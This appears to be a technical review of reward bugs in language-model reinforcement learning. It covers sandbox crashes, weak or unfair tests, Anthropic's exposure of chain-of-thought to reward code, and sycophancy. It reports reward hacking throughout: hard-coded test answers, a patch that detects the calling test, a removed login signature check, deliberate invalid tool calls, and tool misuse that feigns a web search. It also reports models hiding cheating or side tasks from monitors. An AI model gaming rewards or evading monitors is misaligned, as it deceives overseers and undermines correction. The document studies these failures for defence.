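Programs can exit without reporting a result. In hardware-design tasks, a testbench simulates the circuit and checks its outputs. Yang and colleagues found that a testbench could exit before finishing its checks, and their reward code counted a run as a pass if there was no failure message. They changed the code to give the reward only for an explicit pass message.

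Two bugs concerned the end of a session. In 24 Avalon environments, an ungraded input could still end the episode, so one badly formatted submission might lose hours of work. The fix marks the episode as unfinished. The opposite bug let a policy submit again after the final grade. Because an Avalon rollout's score is the sum of all its rewards, grading the same work twice can add its reward to the score twice.

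Avalon rollouts can contain up to nine agents sharing one workspace, which can cause concurrency bugs. For example, one agent may overwrite a file while the grader is reading another agent's submission, making the score depend on timing. The team added locks so that only one agent at a time could use shared resources.

Some fixes caused new errors. Checks against cheating blocked honest builds, and limits on output length cut off the test results. In response, Zarov and colleagues turned some blocks into warnings and made others reversible.

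### Infrastructure failures that count as zero

A sandbox can run out of memory or lose its connection while the policy is working. In most software this is a reliability problem, and the user tries again. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a recovery system for agent training, points out that such a failure can both delay a training sample and change its meaning. If the environment returns 0 after the failure, the training algorithm treats the rollout as a failed attempt at the task.

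Suppose all eight rollouts in a group produce a correct patch. Four of them run the project's full test suite before submitting, which takes more memory, and the sandbox kills two of them. If the killed rollouts score 0, the group has six 1s and two 0s. Each 1 gets an advantage of +0.58 and each 0 gets −1.73. The rollouts that ran the tests average −0.58, and those that skipped them average +0.58. Training then discourages running the tests, even though every patch was correct.

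Long sessions and large builds fail more often, so crashes graded as 0 penalise some behaviours more than others, whereas random crashes would mostly add noise. Zarov and colleagues therefore treat infrastructure health as part of reward correctness. A crashed session that ends with an error can be retried or dropped, but if it returns a 0, that looks like any other grade.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes sandbox failures on a large scale. Reward was rising slowly and training sometimes collapsed, so the KwaiKAT team spent considerable effort adjusting the learning algorithm. A sample of early rollouts then showed that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Nearly full disks led to timeouts that invalidated 6% to 7% of rollouts. Some environment variables set at startup overrode the system's configuration, which caused wrong verdicts on another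 6% to 7% of samples.

After the repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2% and collapses became about ten times rarer. The team also changed other parts of its training, so the repairs may not account for the whole drop in collapses. Still, a tenfold drop is a good reason to check the sandbox before tuning the algorithm.

After detecting that a rollout has no verdict, the reward code must still handle it. For example, a group might have three correct rollouts, three wrong ones and two that crashed. The advantages below use the population standard deviation, as in the earlier examples.

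| Treatment of the two crashed rollouts | Each correct one | Each wrong one | Each crashed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Score them −1 | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Give them the mean of the other six | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Leave them out | +1.00 | −1.00 | none |

The third option looks neutral but isn't. Adding two scores at the mean reduces the standard deviation, which inflates the advantages of the other six. Yang and colleagues use −1 only as a marker and leave the marked rollouts out of the calculation. With m_i equal to 1 for a rollout with a verdict and 0 otherwise, and N the number of verdicts, they compute

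$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i r_i, \qquad A_i = m_i\,\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where σ comes from the same N scores (the team also adds a small constant to σ to avoid division by zero). They divide the loss by the number of valid rollouts too. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trained a software engineering agent, likewise excludes rollouts with container failures from both the reward and the update.

Excluding every crash would create a different bug, because the policy's own code can cause a crash. A wrong solution that never finishes would then receive no negative advantage. Yang and colleagues exclude a failure only if it is on a fixed list of system errors, and only after a retry. They count all other execution failures against the response. Timeouts are hard to classify under any such rule because they may come from an overloaded machine or from an endless loop in the policy's code.

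### Tests that accept wrong patches

Tests can be too weak even when the infrastructure works perfectly. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured this weakness on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. For each of 49 tasks, Rajan asked a language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan gave the model the issue, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, which is the reference fix from the original project.

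A patch that passes the tests might be correct, so Rajan had another model write a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, then compared the results with those from the gold patch. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, covering 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the gold patch, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%.

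The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8% of the total. The tests were the same, so a hackability rate means little unless it comes with the attacker's name. The rate also depends on what information the attacker has. When Rajan withheld the gold patch from Sonnet 5.5, a setup closer to a policy's position in training, the average fell to 32.0%.

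Some of the wrong patches were blatant. One patch to the web framework Django made a function return hard-coded text that the test expected, instead of the contents of a block of binary data. Another patch, to the astronomy library Astropy, looked up which test function was calling the code and changed the code's behaviour only for that test.

However, a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch may still be valid, because the two may differ only on inputs that the issue never mentions. The rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 when the count includes only differences on inputs stated in the issue. The sample is also small, with 49 tasks from only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories.

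These attacks show what the tests allow, but they are a poor guide to how often wrong patches earn reward in practice, because the attacker was told to cheat. Rajan therefore examined patches that had already been used for training. SWE-smith had fine-tuned a model on 5,016 recorded attempts, each selected because its patch passed the tests. The tests acted as a reward by determining which attempts the model was trained on, although the training did not use reinforcement learning.

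Rajan obtained results for 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix. Of these, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the differences and classified 60 patches (6.9% of the 873) as wrong fixes, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. One of the 60 checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned stored answers. Another removed the signature check from a login service.

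The 6.9% is the share of accepted patches that were wrong, which is not the false-positive rate defined earlier. Calculating that rate would also require the number of wrong patches that the tests rejected, and the dataset doesn't include those patches.

A second reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 others as wrong. The share judged wrong is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of these cases, models from the same family wrote the probes, and the patches came from 12 repositories that Rajan did not choose at random. The same procedure judged 5.4% of 485 training patches from R2E-Gym to be wrong. In a later sample of 384 rewarded rollouts from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a stricter review found nine wrong fixes (2.3%). On two of those nine tasks, the tests checked only unrelated changes from the same pull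 request, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn full reward.

Weak tests are common in competition programming as well. *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues) reports that about 4,000 problems in one widely used training set have five or fewer tests each. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) suggests one reason loose tests survive in repository tasks. The developers of SWE-rebench trained a filter to predict whether tests would reject a correct solution, but it doesn't check whether they would accept a wrong one. *Arctic-SWE* found the tests too loose in 21.8% of the SWE-rebench tasks it assessed and 35.5% of those from Scale-SWE, another public set.

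### Tests that reject correct patches

Much unfair rejection remains even after people have screened for it. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of these tasks.

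Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of all 500 tasks were faulty.

The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited tasks. One task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was to include type hints in diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the task description. A correct solution that used any other name failed with an import error before any tests ran.

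In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one missing root in an equation solver, but the original code change had resolved three issues, and the tests covered all of them. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

In training, such a test can push the policy away from correct solutions. If only one rollout in eight happens to choose the name `get_annotation`, it alone gets a positive advantage, and the other correct solutions get negative ones. A policy can also pass by remembering the original project. On a Django task whose tests required an unmentioned parameter, `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 recalled in its chain of thought that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1. Used as a reward, that test would favour recalling Django's history over solving the stated problem.

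OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with a final human check marked 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, while a separate group of engineers marked 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so they could have missed faults in the rest. Some faults caused correct solutions to fail, and others allowed incorrect solutions to pass. Engineers chose inadequate test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline.

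Adding tests to catch wrong patches can cause more correct patches to be rejected. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Its developers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which their new tests depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before reporting their main results.

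*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of SWE-Gym, requires stronger proof that a test is unfair. Two models examine each assertion in the tests that should go from failing to passing after the fix. If either model flags an assertion because it may reject a correct patch, an agent must write an alternative fix and run the tests on it. The audit confirms the error only if the tests reject that fix, though a model still judges whether the fix is reasonable. Repairs usually add the missing requirement to the task description and leave the tests unchanged. A repaired task must pass the audit again without giving away the solution, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs did.

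## Reward bugs that reached real training runs

Faulty reward code has also shaped models that companies went on to release. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed an error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The error let reward code read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The affected episodes all came from three parts of the training mix: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM environments. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

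### Why exposed reasoning matters

Exposing the chain of thought to the graders in those environments was a problem even if every verdict was right. Developers read the chain of thought to find out what a model is planning, and training shapes any text that affects the score. In some cases the reward code with access to the chain of thought included preference models, which estimate how much people would like a response. If a preference model lowers a response's score because the reasoning admits to cheating, training makes the admission less likely, but not necessarily the cheating.

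OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately lowered an agent's reward whenever a monitor flagged its chain of thought. The agent cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

Anthropic's 8% figure measures how often reward code received the model's reasoning, not how often that reasoning affected the reward. The reasoning would have no effect on reward code that only runs a test suite, but it would probably affect a preference model's score.

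Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason without writing the steps down and to keep a secret out of its chain of thought. On mathematics problems, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance, so it was not storing useful information in its exact choice of words. The result from SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, is less reassuring. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview.

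Neither result isolates the error's effect, because Mythos Preview differs from its predecessors in many other ways. Measuring that effect would require training a second model without the exposure. Tracing it across models is harder, because each new Claude model is first trained to imitate transcripts from earlier ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had reported a much smaller exposure two months earlier. It describes a technical error that exposed the model's reasoning to the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Those episodes occurred disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The figure covers only one of the two errors in Opus 4.6, because Anthropic did not disclose the larger one until April.

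Anthropic had controls on its environments. It checks them before training for reward hacks and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward, and it monitors the rollouts during training. In a test, one key part of that monitoring flagged about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to count as a severe issue. But these checks are about how a policy earns its reward, and when reward code receives the reasoning by mistake, the task, the verdict and the policy's actions can all look normal. Anthropic seems to have lacked a check on the data that reaches the reward code, such as changing only the reasoning and seeing whether the score changes.

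### The dispute over Anthropic's process

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticizes Anthropic mainly for repeating the mistake. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the smaller error. It estimates that a few person-hours would have been enough to find the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and that about two more person-weeks would have been enough to build a process that caught most faulty environments before training.

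Redwood suggests reading 100 random inputs to the reward code. At the Mythos Preview rate, about eight of them would have contained reasoning. This check works only if the reader knows that the reasoning shouldn't be there, and Redwood suspects that miscommunication may have been part of the problem. It points to an older model, Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was also exposed to oversight, seemingly because Anthropic had not made avoiding this a clear priority. Without a settled requirement, a reviewer would have had no violation to report.

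Redwood Research speculates that the later errors happened because many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure that all of them avoided this mistake.

Anthropic lists the exposure among several errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It believes these errors pose no significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It rates the model's overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

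The two positions are closer than Redwood's title suggests. Redwood Research accepts that Anthropic's risk assessment doesn't rely much on readable reasoning, and it doesn't treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. One Redwood researcher doubts that the accidents are the main way training has shaped Claude's reasoning text. Ordinary rewards on the final answer may matter more, because Claude sometimes reasons in its answer and doesn't sharply separate the two.

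The remaining disagreement is about how much a process failure matters when the damage is probably small. Redwood's cost estimates come from outside the company and could be too low, but its argument about recurrence doesn't depend on them. An error that persists through the training of three models is good evidence that no routine check covered it, whatever its effect on the models. Redwood concedes that the smaller exposure is a harder case, because it affected fewer than one episode in 10,000 and a sample of 100 would almost certainly have missed it.

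### A research result that may depend on missing text

It can also be unclear whether an experiment has a bug at all. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) reported that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from people's judgements or from a model trained to predict them, made models more convincing to people but not more accurate. Researchers who set out to extend the work read its code and concluded that bugs might explain much of the result.

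In one of the paper's tasks, the policy receives a long story and a question with two possible answers, and must choose one and argue for it. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model could read 4,096, and the remaining text usually did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model scored the argument without access to the story, so it couldn't check the answer either. This left persuasive writing as the main thing to reward.

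The reward rose during training, as it would in a healthy run. The reviewers became suspicious because their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of cases. The paper's published starting checkpoint already chose B 88.5% of the time. Counting the answers by letter, or reading a few complete prompts, would have exposed the problem before anyone trained on it.

When the reviewers supplied the full stories, reward and accuracy rose together. But they had also switched to a model with a longer context and asked it to reason before answering. When they removed the text again in the new setup, accuracy dropped considerably, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The missing text therefore did harm, but the reviewers have not shown that it was enough to produce the original finding. They also reran only one of the paper's settings,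 without human judges.

The researchers reply that reinforcement learning software commonly truncates text, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate judges who have no time to read it. According to the reviewers, neither choice appears in the paper. Disclosing them would have let readers decide whether this was a realistic model of hurried human judges. The result is weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does, though the reviewers accept the general point that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

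### Coding errors in other training runs

In an older incident, the code was clearly wrong. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue text in a positive tone, with a reward based on human labellers' ratings. A refactor, meant to reorganise the code without changing what it did, reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) notes that this would usually lead to incoherent text. However, the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which normally keeps the policy close to the original model, and the output remained fluent. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, which the bug turned into high rewards, so the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text.

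The bug lasted for one training run. The researchers were asleep and noticed it only after the run had finished. OpenAI suggests that labellers needed a way to halt the run, like the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production. A simpler safeguard would have been to score one cheerful passage and one explicit passage after the refactor and compare the scores.

Reward faults can be common before a team adds defences. In the pipeline that *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes, coding agents read the repository's version history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%, edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix at a rate of 1.9%.

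The most surprising fault in that list, with an incidence of 2.5%, was that the grader itself applied the reference patch. The agent had not misbehaved, but the reward no longer depended on what it had done. If every rollout in a group passes for this reason, the reward curve rises without any learning, as with Open-R1's old default reward of 1.

Finding no exploits in training rollouts is weak evidence that an environment is sound, because rollouts show only the exploits that the current policy happens to find. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a repair task in which the agent cloned the latest version of the plotting library matplotlib and inspected the file it needed. When the MiMo team deliberately searched for exploits, it found many that had not appeared in training and that its existing clean-up did not cover.

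LLM judges have also failed in live training. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes a grader that its developers also tried as a reward function. On search tasks that needed only one final action, the policy learned to produce output that overwhelmed the judge and earned false positives. The developers stopped this by adding a general check on output style. During a training run at OpenAI, an agent discovered two hacks that affected nearly all of its environments. Each continued until the team noticed it and patched the underlying bugs by hand.

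Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on live use, converting users' reactions into rewards. It can release an updated model every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the training code originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

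The same loophole opens when a team excludes every sandbox crash from training. Cursor closed it by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

### Rewards that worked as written

Composer's other hack is closer to a bad objective. Part of the model's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often the right response, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without a fix. The team caught the change through monitoring and modified the reward.

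Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training, because real users are trying to get work done and will notice it. This safeguard depends on users disliking the behaviour. In April 2025, a small group of users tested a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and seemed to like it. But the update turned out to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

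OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The code for each component may still have worked as its programmer intended.

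OpenAI began the release on 24 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and started a full rollback the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours, so the behaviour was live for around five days. Some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' impressions. It has since committed to adding a sycophancy evaluation and to treating such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

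A stranger case went on for months because each symptom looked harmless. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. The company measured the increase but did not find it alarming. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that goblins became still more common with GPT-5.4. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

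To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, as it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. One likely reason is that OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as examples for later models to imitate.

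OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and picked up the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt of Codex, its coding product. The missing control was a comparison of the rewards given to matched outputs. OpenAI had counted the creature words in November but didn't make this comparison until after the second increase.

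A form of reward hacking can also become more common after a developer has identified it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. According to a retrospective test, an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this before release. Its frequency was harder to predict. In ChatGPT, the rate was 11.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2. A simulation forecast that it would fall to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

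## How to judge the severity of a reward bug

A team that finds a bug in its reward code has to decide whether to stop the training run, fix the bug before the next run, or simply record it. The error rate alone is a poor guide. In one controlled experiment, a grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random cost the policy 3.4 points of accuracy, while a grader that accepted any response containing the word "python" cost it 85 points. Four questions separate such cases better:

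1. Which way does the error go? False positives are usually more dangerous than false negatives.
2. Can the policy trigger it? The danger is greatest when one feature of the response, such as a word, a format or a file edit, produces the error on many tasks.
3. How often does it happen now, and is the rate rising? Someone has to judge a random sample of the policy's recent rollouts, both accepted and rejected, because rates from another model may not apply.
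4. What else might the behaviour teach? A habit of opening with "Certainly" does little harm elsewhere, but a habit of tampering with tests might.

The most urgent bugs are false positives that the policy can trigger on many tasks and that are becoming more common. Tampering with the grader is just as urgent, even if it has happened only once. This ranking combines findings from separate experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

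### What random errors cost

Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt is correct. A systematic error depends on the task or the response, for example on a keyword. Random errors are easier to analyse. A correct attempt earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻, where ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate, and a wrong attempt earns ρ⁺, the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

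$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

This is Youden's J, which the Avalon-M1 team adopted as a scoring formula. The expected score of an attempt is therefore ρ⁺ + J r*, where r* is the reward it deserves. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the constant ρ⁺ and leaves the correct signal multiplied by J. If J is 0, the scores contain no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

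GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the resulting gap between the average advantage of a correct rollout and that of a wrong one:

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = \rho^+ + Jc,$$

where c is the share of rollouts that are correct and q the share that earn reward.

Two graders with different error rates can have the same J. A strict grader that accepts 2% of wrong attempts and rejects 30% of correct ones has a J of 1 − 0.02 − 0.30 = 0.68. A lenient grader that accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 12% of correct ones also has a J of 0.68.

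| Correct rollouts | Rewarded attempts that are wrong: strict | Rewarded attempts that are wrong: lenient | Advantage gap: strict | Advantage gap: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 67% | 2.40 | 1.54 |
| 50% | 3% | 19% | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| 90% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 1.41 | 1.74 |

On hard tasks, two-thirds of the lenient grader's rewards go to wrong attempts, and it pushes less strongly towards correct answers than the other grader, though it pushes more strongly on easy tasks. The formula assumes large groups. In groups of eight, the differences are smaller but in the same direction.

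A larger risk, which neither rate measures, is that training can make a grader's errors more frequent. Suppose that all of the strict grader's false positives come from one phrase that makes it accept any response, while the lenient grader's errors are scattered across unrelated tasks. Training can then spread the phrase to every response, so that the strict grader accepts everything. Its ρ⁺ is then 1, its ρ⁻ is 0, and its J has fallen from 0.68 to 0, while the lenient grader's J may barely change. If the lenient grader had this flaw instead, the risks would be reversed.

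Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems while flipping the verdicts at set rates. The model started at about 13% accuracy. After 1,410 steps it reached 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% with a J of 0.7, and 13.4% with a J of 0. With a J of −0.1, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

The theory predicts that training eventually reaches the same accuracy for any positive J, and that noise only slows it down. The experiment stopped too early to confirm this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on grade-school word problems with two small Qwen models, and the accuracy gap persisted even with much more compute. If a team has a fixed budget, slower training usually also produces a worse model.

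Severity also depends on how errors are distributed within a group. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, randomly inverted the test results of entire groups while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write code. With 20% of groups inverted, late performance stayed within 1 point of a clean run, although the confidence interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. Inverting a group reverses all its advantages, so on average the group still contributes 1 − 2p of the clean signal, where p is the chance of inversion. Flipping individual rollouts corrupts the comparisons within the group. Doing this to 10% of rollouts lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863, though with just two runs.

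Some models tolerate much less reward noise than others. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

False negatives in real checkers also measurably lower performance. *TinyV* (2025) found that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts on average during training. Early in training, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems, but by a language model's labels the figure was 35%. The policy could have learned from the other 15% of problems but didn't. Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 51.8 with the faulty checker and 54.5 after repairing the false negatives, so the bug is worth fixing but rarely justifies stopping a run.

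### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues inserted known errors into an otherwise perfect grader. They trained each policy for 500 steps to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. The table gives accuracy on new problems after training.

| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
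| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two keywords had different effects because each came with a different behaviour. Policies that learned to write "Certainly" put it before mostly sound arithmetic, so accuracy stopped improving once every response earned reward. Policies that learned to write "python" wrote a block of code and then made up its output.

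Egashira and colleagues computed the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to the responses containing it. A negative value means responses with the trigger tend to be worse than average. They trained 51 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative value tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value usually died out. For instance, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial responses and had a value of −0.13. With that phrase as the trigger, the policy ended up repeating its prompt and scored 0.02. "Let me verify" had nearly the same value, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial responses, and the policy trained with it scored 0.89.

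The severity of a reward bug also depends on how reliably it gives false reward. When the trigger "python" earned false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect grader. These results come from one trigger on one arithmetic task, so 50% is not a general safety threshold.

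A bug that ruins one policy can be harmless to another. A small instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" on these problems, so it never triggered the false positive. But that model was already good at producing nearly correct answers, and it collapsed at every tolerance the researchers tried except the smallest, 0.0001, where it plateaued. The cascade that Xin audited also uses a tolerance of 0.0001. The comparison is imperfect because near misses are much easier to produce with long decimals than with small integers.

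A reward bug that causes fewer errors at the start of training can still do more harm. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the grader made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the policies ended up worse. The one-sided tolerance probably taught the policies to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Policies have also found triggers in real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a judge that accepted stock openings. After the run, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. If a team knows that its judge accepts empty replies, it is risky to wait and see whether the policy finds them.

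### Leaks that grow and leaks that stay put

Some false positives persist through training without doing much damage. Zhang preregistered the hypotheses and analysis for the experiment on weak Python tests described earlier. In the main comparison, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 exercises from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, with five random seeds. The model earned reward by passing the original tests in one arm, and about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise instead in the other.

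After 400 steps, the weak tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out exercises, the policy trained with the strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the weak tests. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest negligible gap. Continuing training to 800 steps showed no growth in the false positives.

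This result calls for caution, partly because the weak and strong suites often test different things. Zhang's audit confirmed that about 48% of the false positives were wrong programs, so many of the others may only reflect disagreements between the suites. Even so, rewarding real mistakes for several hundred steps had little visible effect on average.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found the opposite pattern in the rule-learning task mentioned earlier, in which a policy can list the labels of the examples instead of finding the rule behind them. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in the grader. The weak grader checked the labels, and the stronger one also renamed every object in the problem and checked the answer again, which catches answers that list names instead of stating a rule. In the copy trained with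 the weak grader, both graders' rewards rose together until about step 250. The stronger grader's reward then levelled off while the weak grader's kept rising, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. No gap appeared in the copy trained with the stronger grader.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that some tricks apply more widely than others. Listing labels works on every problem, so rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on the next. In Zhang's largest category of false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no common behaviour to reinforce. But the policies also differed in size and family, and neither experiment isolates the effect of how widely the trick applies.

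Helff and colleagues also found that OLMo-3-32B produced no shortcuts on 1,000 test problems, while OLMo-3.1, which had the same set-up but longer reinforcement learning, produced 13. Engineers who find a low rate should therefore count again later in the run, especially on the hardest tasks, where the shortcuts were concentrated.

A third experiment links the size of the damage to how a grader ranks responses. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which facts mattered to each decision. They then trained policies against graders with seven kinds of defect, while an exact grader scored every rollout in the background.

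Training with the exact grader raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. Another grader checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient for the decision. Citing extra facts never lowered its score, so the policies trained with it padded their answers. One explanation cited eight facts when three would have been enough. In one run, the grader's score was 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

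Other defects did little harm. A grader that used an outdated version of the access rules gave scores that were far too low, yet policies trained with it still reached 0.875 and 0.840. It still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO learns from comparisons within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measure *selection error*, the probability that a grader gives the worse of two responses the higher score. It was 0.208 for the grader that rewarded padding and 0.042 for one with an outdated rule. In triage, a bug that reverses rankings is more urgent than a larger one that lowers every score in a group by the same amount.

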